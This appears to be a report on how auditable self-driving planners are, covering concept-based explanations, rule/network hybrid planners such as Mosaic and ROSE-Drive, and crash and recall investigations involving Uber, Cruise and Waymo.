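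CW-Net's developers insert a layer into the middle of a trained planner that estimates how strongly each of several named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", applies to the scene. The planner's last stage must use these estimates when scoring possible trajectories, and a screen shows them to the person in the car. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained the layer on 130 million labelled scenes and to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov, who works at Motional and helped develop CW-Net, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that driving performance changed by less than 1 percent.

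The developers call the explanations "causally faithful" because the decision passes through the concepts. If the car brakes, the numbers on the screen helped determine the braking. This is an advantage over explanations that a separate program produces afterwards, the kind Rudin mainly criticized.

Concepts that are faithful in this sense can still be wrong. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter report on the *Nature* paper, notes that the paper's supplementary results include errors in classifying concepts. The screen can therefore show a number that influenced the car next to a concept name that does not describe the road.

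A wrong concept can still be informative, as one road test showed. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped anyway. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data. The display gave the engineers a better place to start looking because it identified the mistaken concept behind the stop. It did not explain why the network had produced that concept.

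In one case, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the display showed a low value for "close to cyclist", and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified, because the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a backup system with its own emergency braking had stopped the car each time.

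Accounts of the cause differ slightly. MIT News says the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown explains more precisely that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. Tomov notes that this was an early experimental planner with known gaps.

An outside observer would have seen a series of safe stops, and without the display the driver would have had no reason to doubt the planner. But the display was not conclusive, because CW-Net sometimes misclassifies concepts. A low value for "close to cyclist" could also have meant that the concept layer had missed a cyclist the planner did respond to. The researchers had to examine the backup system's actions to find out what had happened.

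An auditor could also have found the fault more simply by checking the planner's list of inputs, which is readable even when the weights are not. The list did not include cyclists, so the planner could not respond to them directly.

### Whether the display helps people predict the car

CW-Net's developers also tested its effect on people, which few researchers in this field do. On a private track, the explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately, according to MIT News. The developers also ran larger online studies using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas.

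The Rundown describes two of these online studies. One involved 9 experts from Motional and 30 people without special knowledge. The other analysed answers from 99 participants and compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This comparison is fairer than showing the other group nothing, because any extra information on a screen might make people pay more attention. The concepts improved people's predictions, including in surprising situations.

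These results contrast with the apartment-price experiments, in which a visible formula made people worse at noticing the model's errors. One possible reason is that people can compare a concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" directly with the road. Someone who reads that label while looking at an empty road immediately knows something is wrong, but people looking at a price formula have no such contradiction to notice.

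A human was driving when the car recorded the public-road scenes for the 99-person study, so the planner's decisions had no effect on what happened in them. According to The Rundown's summary of their project page, the developers call CW-Net a proof of concept that they tested with one type of planner in a small number of scenarios. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen, and a display that distracts them from the road could itself be dangerous. No group in the 99-person study saw a rule-based planner's trace, so the study can't show which kind of record is easier to use.

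### Explanations in words

Some driving models produce text. Alpamayo-R1, an earlier relative of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, plans a trajectory and writes out its reasoning. Hint-AD adds a language model to an existing end-to-end system and trains the language model's descriptions to match the system's internal activity. Gagvani and colleagues class such text as an additional output because it does not identify the internal features that the planner used. Tomov similarly warns that explanations in natural language may be easy to understand without being accurate.

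Suppose a model stops the car behind the parked van from the street scene and generates the explanation "waiting for the oncoming car to pass". The easiest way for an auditor to test this explanation is to compare it with the car's trajectory. If the text mentions waiting but the car pulls out, the explanation is wrong. But the text can match the trajectory even if the oncoming car didn't affect the decision, for example because the network would have stopped behind any van.

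A better test, which works on any planner, is to remove the oncoming car from the scene and run the model again. If the self-driving car still stops instead of passing the van, the stated reason for stopping was wrong.

Neither test shows whether the text affected the decision. To find out, the auditor has to keep the scene the same and change the text, for instance to "the road is clear", before the model produces its trajectory. If the plan stays the same, the text had no influence on it. If the car pulls out in front of the oncoming traffic, the text influenced the plan, but the auditor has found a new danger, since a single wrong sentence can cause a crash.

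Training a model to make its words agree with its trajectory should improve its results on the first test. The other two tests would still be necessary, because a model can learn to describe its plan accurately without using the description to choose it. LAD, for instance, skips its written description when time is short, so it can choose a trajectory without one.

### Training a network on a rule-based planner's traces

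Gao and colleagues tried to avoid invented reasons by training a driving network on reasons taken from rule-based planners. Most training text for driving models comes from people or language models that look at a recorded drive and guess why the driver acted. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* instead uses execution traces logged from IDM, PDM-Closed and a third planner. These traces contain the quantities each planner used to compute its trajectory, so the paper describes the reasoning as faithful by construction.

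That description is right for the traces, but the network is a different system from the planner. In the IDM trace with the red light, the car was 11.6 metres from the light and the required gap was 12.9 metres. IDM used those two distances to calculate braking of 0.28 m/s². A network trained on many such records can write "12.9 metres" and output gentle braking without using one to produce the other, since both could come separately from the camera image. Imitation learning trains the network on faithful records but doesn't force its own calculation to follow the same steps.

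Errors are easier to catch in this format than in free text. An auditor can put the network's stated speed and distances into the IDM formula and check whether they give the stated braking. If the objects' positions are known, the auditor can also run the original planner on the same scene and compare the two records. A mismatch proves that something is wrong, but the network could pass both checks without having used the reasons it gave.

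The formula also allows an exact version of the test in which the auditor changes the text, because the auditor can calculate how much the plan should change, which is impossible with a free-text explanation. If the auditor replaces 11.6 metres with 30 metres in the network's record before it produces a plan, and the required gap stays at 12.9 metres, IDM's acceleration becomes 1 − 0.035 − 0.185, or about +0.78 m/s². A network that relied on its written reasoning would switch from gentle braking to acceleration of about that size. If it kept braking, the record would accompany the decision without causing it.

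Even a network that passed this test would inherit the planner's faults. A trace from PDM-Closed can accurately record why the car swerved past pedestrians at speed, and a network trained on such traces may learn to swerve the same way and to output a correct explanation.

### Matching the tools to the four audit tasks

Only CW-Net has direct evidence from people on whether it helps them predict a car's next move. Sparse features are much less suitable for this. In the autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard selected, up to 64 of 256 features can be active for a single trajectory, many features have no clear name, and the planner compares a whole set of trajectories. Verbal explanations are far easier to read, but they help with prediction only if they are reliable.

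These tools are more useful for tracing, where an investigator has time to run experiments. A concept display or a set of active features can suggest a cause, which the investigator can test by editing the scene or suppressing the feature. An investigator with a PDM-Closed trace also has to run what-if tests to find the decisive object, but starts with a complete record of the scores. An autoencoder's record is incomplete by an unknown amount, and CW-Net's depends on concepts that are sometimes wrong.

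The experiments examined particular scenes and didn't check any property across all possible cases, so they can reveal a dangerous dependency but can't establish that there are no others. Proofs about neural controllers don't require readable features, because they relate the network's inputs to its outputs. Tools for looking inside a policy help with checking by suggesting better test cases, such as the red light with no car ahead.

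Motzkus and Bernhard altered a trained planner's behaviour by setting three numbers to zero, which takes far less work than collecting new data and retraining. The edit applied to every scene, though, and they learned only by rerunning the benchmark that the planner made less progress. Editing a scoring rule can have side effects too, as the example with three competing proposals showed. But an engineer who lowers the weight on progress in PDM-Closed knows before any test that the planner will tend to choose slower trajectories, whereas nobody has yet worked out what feature 177 represents.

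## Planners that combine rules with a trained policy

Developers can also leave a trained policy unchanged and write rules around it. Several of the highest-scoring planners on nuPlan, such as Diffusion Planner with refinement, are such hybrids. An auditor can read the rules in a hybrid, but how much this helps depends on how much of the driving the rules determine.

### Three ways to divide the work

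Rules can choose among trajectories that a network proposes. In the street scene with the parked van, the network might propose three: pull out now, wait for the oncoming car to pass and then pull out, or stay behind the van. A written formula scores them 0, 0.8 and 0.5, so the car waits. The scores show why waiting was chosen, and an engineer can change the ranking by editing a weight. But nobody can predict the car's behaviour from the formula alone, because the behaviour also depends on what the network proposes. If the network had not proposed waiting, the car would have stayed behind the van, and the scores would not show why the better option was missing.

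Rules can also veto or correct a network's output. For example, the network may produce a single command to pull out, which a rule replaces with braking because an oncoming car is less than 8 seconds away. This arrangement is well suited to checking because the rule limits the car's behaviour whatever the network does, provided the rule's inputs are correct. However, a person can't learn from the rule why the network planned to pull out, or what the car will do when no rule applies. An engineer can forbid a behaviour by adding a rule but can't add a new manoeuvre this way.

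Finally, rules and a network can divide control by task or by channel, such as steering and speed. The network might steer around the van while a program sets the speed and makes the car wait for a gap. Engineers can use a log to trace the wait to the program, but the steering remains unexplained. They can predict only the part of the car's behavior that the program controls. This kind of planner is harder to check than one with a veto, because a speed that is safe on one path may be dangerous on another. Engineers can edit the program without retraining the network, but they have to test the edit with the network's paths.

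### How Mosaic chooses between two planners

Le Large and colleagues built Mosaic to choose between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\*, a trained network with some post-processing. It uses an arbitration graph, a structure in which separate planners propose actions and written "arbitrators" select one:

1. Each planner proposes one trajectory.
2. A verifier rejects a trajectory if the car would cause a collision within 2 seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their current speed and heading.
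3. If both trajectories pass, a formula scores them and the car follows the better one. FlowDrive\* wins ties.
4. If neither passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

The scoring formula resembles PDM-Closed's:

score = (collision × road area × direction × minimum progress) × (7 · time to collision + 5 · progress + 2 · comfort) / 14

Most of the score's terms can take any value between 0 and 1. The collision term is 1 minus the share of the car's outline that would overlap another object. A 5 percent overlap with another vehicle therefore lowers the score by only 5 percent, and the term never falls below 0.5 for a stationary obstacle. The verifier catches such collisions only when they are less than 2 seconds away. An auditor can find this weakness in the published formula and build a test for it.

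Le Large and colleagues measured the effects of verification and selection separately on the 1,118 Val14 scenarios with reacting traffic:

| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive\*, original | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's verifier | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive\* with Mosaic's verifier | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
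| Both planners, no verifier | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
| Mosaic | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

Each original planner had 25 collisions, while Mosaic had 16. The verifier and the stronger emergency brake account for the whole improvement, since FlowDrive\* had 15 collisions with the verifier and no second planner. Choosing between the planners raised the score and led to fewer complete failures.

The verifier is stricter than the planners' own safety checks, which worked only below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and braked at about 4 m/s². The main description of PDM-Closed does not mention this speed limit. If it also applied in the jaywalker tests, the emergency brake could not have helped a car travelling faster than 5 m/s. Braking harder also makes a 2-second horizon more useful. A car can stop for a stationary obstacle 2 seconds ahead from 16 m/s if it brakes at 4 m/s², and from 32 m/s if it brakes at 8 m/s², although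 a wet road may not allow such hard braking.

Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 remaining collisions to problems in the simulation, two to nuPlan assigning fault to the wrong vehicle, and four to the verifier's simple forecast and noise in the object data.

Mosaic scored 54.10 on interPlan's rare situations, 22.8 percent above FlowDrive\*, the better of its two planners. At crash sites, each planner scored 0 alone, but Mosaic scored 29.8, presumably by switching between them during a drive. Only ten scenarios involve crash sites, so as few as three successful drives could produce this average. Mosaic brought no improvement at construction sites. RAD, which uses only rules, scored 72 on interPlan, so Mosaic's gain does not show that rare situations require a network.

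The log records which planner produced each trajectory and why any trajectory was rejected. PDM-Closed scored higher in 28.8 percent of time steps and FlowDrive\* in 18.6 percent. The other 52.6 percent were ties, which go to FlowDrive\*. The network therefore supplied the winning proposal in about 71 percent of steps, and in most of those the log shows only that PDM-Closed did not score higher. An investigator would have to study the network to find out why the car followed that path.

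Ghosh and colleagues' RAD-LAD also lets written rules choose between rule-based proposals and a network's plan, so the same gap can occur there.

### A guard that can only restrict the car

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, placed a guard made of five written rules between a trained driving model, TFv6, and the car's controls. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule limits a command. If TFv6's command exceeds a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

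The speed command ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). For a red light, the limit is:

safe speed = √(2·b·d), limit = (safe speed − current speed) / c

Here b is the assumed braking rate, d is the distance to the stop line minus a safety margin, and c is a constant that converts a speed difference into a command. Suppose b is 4 m/s², d is 10 m, c is 5 m/s and the car is travelling at 10 m/s. The safe speed is then 8.9 m/s, which limits the command to −0.21. If TFv6's command is 0.6, the guard sends −0.21 instead. An auditor who has both commands and these inputs can reproduce the correction exactly.

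By this calculation, the guard may also brake too gently at first. Stopping from 10 m/s within 10 metres requires a deceleration of 5 m/s², and a fifth of full braking produces much less than that in most cars. The guard brakes harder as the car gets closer, but the safety margin has to make up for the gentle start. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections "safe by construction" if perception is correct, but a proof of this would have to cover the whole approach to the light.

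Tests of the guard used Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark that presents each hazard once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar scenes, the share of routes the car completed cleanly rose from 70.7 to 81.3 percent, and pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes. In the familiar scenes, the guard lowered the driving score from 90.2 to 86.7. It also slowed the car, and the share of routes with a low-speed penalty rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent.

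The guard can't replace a bad plan with a better one. In one case, TFv6 planned a route into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car until time ran out. The guard also depends on the network it is meant to check. It treats an obstacle as a threat only if it lies close to TFv6's planned path, and it narrows this zone when the path appears to lead around the obstacle. An error in the planned path could therefore prevent a readable rule from applying. Radar is a partial safeguard, and it triggered braking for a painted wall that TFv6 had treated as open road.

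*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a similar rule layer, SafetyNet, which changes a network's trajectory if it is physically impossible, breaks a traffic rule or is likely to cause a collision. Such layers can hide faults when they work well, as the backup system did in the CW-Net road test with the cyclist. Auditors should therefore review a layer's interventions even when there was no crash.

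### Dividing control by time, situation or decision

PDM-Hybrid, the version of PDM-Closed that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, uses a network to correct only the later points of a trajectory. Those points barely affect how the car moves, so PDM-Hybrid's driving is as easy to audit as PDM-Closed's. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct every point, the score in traffic that reacts to the car fell from 92 to 58.

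For their 2026 benchmark, Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid planner in which PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its proposals score 0, and then a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over. An investigator can easily trace why the handover happened, but can't tell from the log why the policy drove as it did afterward. Handovers happen in the situations that the rules handle worst, which are also the ones most likely to need investigation.

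The planner in Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, uses a language model to suggest three to six rules for each scene. A logic solver combines them with fixed safety rules to choose an action and a target speed, and a network generates the path. An auditor therefore has to examine a rule set that changes from scene to scene.

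In their worked example, the planner makes the correct decision, but the network initially brakes too weakly to carry it out. A car is travelling at 6.9 m/s when a pedestrian crosses 4.5 metres ahead. The planner decides to yield, with a target speed of zero, and the log records the reason as a time to collision of 0.89 seconds. Stopping within 4.5 metres takes braking of 5.3 m/s², but the network starts at about 2 m/s². It also plans from a speed about 2 m/s below the true one, and even from that lower speed the car would need 6 metres to stop at the initial braking rate. The car would not have stopped in time unless it then braked much harder or the pedestrian moved away. Wei and AbdAlmageed call the trajectory safe, but they ran only open-loop tests.

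*Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses code only to calculate how the car itself would move under each candidate plan, while a network predicts collisions and other consequences in the scene. Adding the code to two other planners raised their scores by about 2 points out of 100. Inspecting the code can show only why a plan was too abrupt, not why the network rated it safe.

### ROSE-Drive and the merge log

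In *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trained driving model steers and sets the speed by default. Written programs called skills can take over steering, speed or both to merge, cross traffic, pass an obstacle or obey a traffic rule. Another skill adjusts the route instructions that the model receives.

Every quarter of a second, the system sends camera images to a small vision-language model, which processes pictures and text. This model proposes tasks, such as merging into a stream of traffic. The system then uses written conditions to check whether the task matches the detected objects and whether another skill is already using the channels the task needs. A skill keeps control until further checks show that the driving model can continue. After a merge, the driving model drives on trial for up to 2 seconds, during which the skill can take back control.

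Coding agents improved the skills in three stages, using records of simulated drives. Huang and colleagues did not use the 36 routes of the Longest6 benchmark in this process. On these routes, the driving score rose from 25 to 36, 44 and then 52 for the AutoMoT model, and from 22 to 36, 39 and then 47 for the SimLingo model. The first increase includes the effect of adding the vision-language model and, for SimLingo, lidar data. The later increases came from revisions to the code, since the weights of all the networks stayed fixed.

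Gains on other unseen routes were uneven. On one version of the Bench2Drive benchmark, AutoMoT's success rate stayed at 93 percent on routes the agents had not used, though it rose from 45 to 91 percent on routes they had used. On Fail2Drive, the driving score on unused routes rose from 79 to 92.

Huang and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered, with one run on each of 62 Bench2Drive routes:

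| Configuration | Successful routes |
|---|---|
| ROSE-Drive with AutoMoT | 60 |
| Readable decision trees propose the tasks | 50 |
| An active skill controls the whole car | 41 |
| AutoMoT alone | 39 |
| A rule-based motion planner replaces AutoMoT | 27 |

Combining the model's steering with a skill's speed worked much better than letting the skill control both. The rule-based replacement's 27 successes are only weak evidence against rules in general, because PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of other vehicles, scores about as well as ROSE-Drive on the full benchmark. Imperfect perception may therefore explain much of the difference.

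One merge illustrates what the log can reveal:

| Time | Task | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.45 s | active | driving model | skill |
| 10.05 s | active | driving model | skill |
| 14.05 s | finished | controller follows the model's stored path | controller |

During the merge, the driving model commanded full braking, but the skill applied the throttle instead. An investigator can see that the car would have braked without the skill, and can examine the gap and vehicle speeds that the skill used. But they can't tell from the log why the model commanded braking. The braking may have been unnecessary, or it may have been a response to something in the camera images that was missing from the skill's list of objects.

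ROSE-Drive is harder to check than a guard that can only slow the car, because its skills can accelerate the car when the network commands braking. A separate filter checks the final command for collisions and traffic-rule violations, but it also relies on what the sensors and perception networks detect. Auditors should look first at the cases where a skill overrode braking.

In the log of a different merge, the driving model again commanded full braking, possibly because the car was travelling at 10.9 m/s, above the model's configured maximum of 9.7 m/s. The skill kept control until the handover checks passed, and the model took over after a trial of 0.2 seconds. An investigator could test this explanation by repeating the scene at a lower speed.

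### What auditors have to read and who reviews it

As with PDM-Closed, a person can understand each step of ROSE-Drive without being able to predict the result. A task can go through nine kinds of operation, from proposal to release, and the driving model must meet up to six conditions before its trial after a merge. Two of these conditions use the RSS formula, which, with the published constants, requires two cars travelling at 10 m/s to be at least 13.7 metres apart. Anyone can check this figure, but the merging skill also searches many combinations of position, speed and acceleration over the next 8 seconds.

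Huang and colleagues do not report how many lines of code the skills contain. The list of task types stayed the same in all three stages, which limits how many concepts an auditor has to learn. But the code for each task can still grow, much as ADRD's decision trees became deeper in denser traffic.

The written skills also depend on a network to propose the right task. An auditor can read every line of the merging program and still not know when the vision-language model will propose a merge. Decision trees can make this choice readable, but using them in the 62-route test reduced successes from 60 to 50.

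The coding agents, which used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, analysed driving records, revised the code and helped run the tests. Huang and colleagues describe no step in which a person had to approve a revision. Automated tests included routes that the system already handled well. Testing on these routes can reveal some side effects of a revision, but only in situations that occur on them.

One revision changed when the task of crossing a junction can start. Previously, when a vehicle partly blocked the lane just before a junction, the crossing task could reserve the controls first, which prevented the task of passing the vehicle from starting. The crossing task now waits if there is enough room to finish passing before the junction. The reason for the change is easy to understand, but a human reviewer would also have to work out how the delay affects other tasks that need the same controls.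 Changes to the merging program need similar care because it also handles crossings.

None of the developers of Mosaic, the TFv6 guard or ROSE-Drive tested whether outside readers could understand their rules or logs. A reviewer can at least compare two versions of a skill line by line and see exactly what an agent changed, which isn't possible with retrained network weights.

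## Crash investigations, recalls and approval rules

After a crash, investigators have to work out from a company's records why a car behaved as it did. Two crashes led to unusually detailed public accounts, and written logic contributed to both. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

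### The pedestrian whose path Uber's software kept forgetting

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, had access to the car's internal data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the data to reconstruct the crash. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at 44 mph (71 km/h). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The agency calculated that an attentive driver could have braked as late as 3.5 seconds after the radar detected her and still stopped in time.

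The table condenses the agency's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
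| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software never predicted that the pedestrian would cross the road. It based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a typical goal for its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated her as a new object. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Even the correct label might not have helped much, because the software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking the person's positions while the label stayed "pedestrian".

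The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its design classed a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a faster build-up of braking than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently, as it did here with 0.2 seconds left.

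Anyone can estimate the effect of the pause from these public limits. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s when the pause began. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 19.3²/(2 × 22.3), or about 8.4 m/s², which is over the limit. If the car had begun to brake at once but kept to both limits, it would still have reached the point of impact at about 35 mph. With the faster braking build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have arrived at about 23 mph. Removing the pause would have achieved little unless Uber had also raised the limit on braking build-up, and recognising the danger earlier would have helped far more.

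NTSB describes the discarded history, the missing goal and the pause as features of the design, and they worked as intended. The unstable labels were a perception problem, which the agency considers a limitation developers should expect and plan for. Because of how the logic was written, this problem led the system to fail to predict her path.

Uber gave investigators a comprehensive dataset and a playback of the sensor data, which they used to build the timeline and find the faults. Speed and braking data alone would have shown only that the car slowed too late. To find out why, investigators needed the labels and predicted paths, and an explanation of the rules that connected them.

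Uber could have read its own rules at any time, and the danger from jaywalkers was familiar. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and operator training included motorised pedestrian dummies. But Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of road testing. It relied on the operator to step in if the software failed, and about five months before the crash it had begun to cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

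The repairs were easy to describe. Uber's software now kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the pause in stages, testing for side effects. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so that result does not show how the change would have worked at 44 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

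Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the emergency braking avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

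### Cruise's pull-over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released two investigations that it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Exponent's account of the second movement runs as follows:

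1. The car's collision detection system registered an impact and had to decide which side of the car it was on. For this it used the object's tracked position just before contact.
2. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar sensors could see only her raised leg. The tracked position was wrong, and the system concluded that the impact was on the side.
3. Cruise's collision protocol assigned a response to each level of severity. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but for this side impact the protocol called for a stop in the outermost lane.
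4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the spot and drove on to find another.
5. The woman's body held back the car, and its wheels turned by different amounts. A separate monitor treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. Without that, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The protocol followed its instructions using a wrong position and a wrong map. Proofs about written rules have the same weakness because they also assume correct inputs.

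The protocol also had a flaw that an auditor could have found before any crash by asking whether the car could ever move after hitting someone. Exponent notes that the protocol treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. It therefore allowed the car to drive on after hitting a presumed pedestrian, as long as the impact seemed to be on the side. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

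Other problems arose before the impact, some involving the deep-learning model Cruise used to predict how road users would move. When the pedestrian first walked across the robotaxi's lane, the model predicted that she would be clear by the time the car arrived, so the car sped up by 8 mph while she was in front of it. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other action to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A written rule could have required the car to do the same, whatever the model predicted.

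Almost 5 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, it predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, but did not consider what would happen if the woman and the Nissan collided. The public copy of Exponent's report lacks much of the description of the planner, so an outsider cannot tell whether this gap was in code or in a trained network.

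The experts disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to begin braking 0.78 seconds before contact, at the moment she landed in its lane. It sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that a computer should react faster than a human driver, since companies promote their cars as having quick reactions and superior sensors.

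Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise reviewing the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. They also read design documents and interviewed staff. Few outsiders get such access. The public version of Exponent's report withholds the tables that appear to set out the collision responses, so readers have to rely on Exponent's description of how the protocol works, even though Cruise's own engineers can read the logic.

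Regulators at first had even less information. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, but nobody mentioned it in the initial meetings. Cruise's representatives planned to show a video instead of describing what happened, and in several meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead anyone, but Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Exponent was also working for Cruise.

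Cruise then recalled its software. The company said that after some collisions, the detection system could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes this description of the defect in a document on its own investigation.

Neither commissioned report explains why Cruise had not found this earlier, because both excluded the company's safety processes. Quinn Emanuel records that staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The crash was also Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of driving, so road experience had given engineers little reason to question the protocol. Koopman counters that other people's mistakes are a normal part of traffic, and a robotaxi has to respond sensibly to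 them.

### Waymo's recall over school buses

The documents on Waymo contain much less detail about design. In December 2025, the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. In its filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to two parts of the software. An existing feature kept Waymo's cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus and make the car move.

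Waymo does not disclose in the filing whether the feature or the prediction method was written code, a trained network or a mixture, so the recall isn't evidence against either approach. It shows that changing one part of a driving system can cause a fault in a part nobody edited, much as adding a proposal can reverse PDM-Closed's choice between two existing ones.

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September 2025. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such cases and identified the cause, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. According to Waymo, the cars now prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

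The repair may not have stopped Waymo's vehicles from passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A week after Waymo finished the update, a NHTSA official emailed the company to ask about 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). On 9 November 2026, the agency opened a second inquiry to examine whether the recall had worked (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). NHTSA states in the opening notice that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete (*Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*).

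The new inquiry is meant to determine whether those incidents had a different cause or Waymo's explanation in the recall filing was incomplete. Even a clear, specific explanation written by the people who built the system can leave out part of what went wrong, so checking whether the fault returns after a repair is a better test of the explanation than judging how convincing it sounds.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging, but a car can break the rule without being cited. Schools in Atlanta have also reported six violations. NTSB's own investigation centres on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and includes similar ones there. That month, NHTSA opened a separate case, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), after a crash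 report that recorded one injury.

### Tesla's change of design

According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets with a neural network. Tesla trained the network on millions of video clips. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance product that the driver has to supervise.

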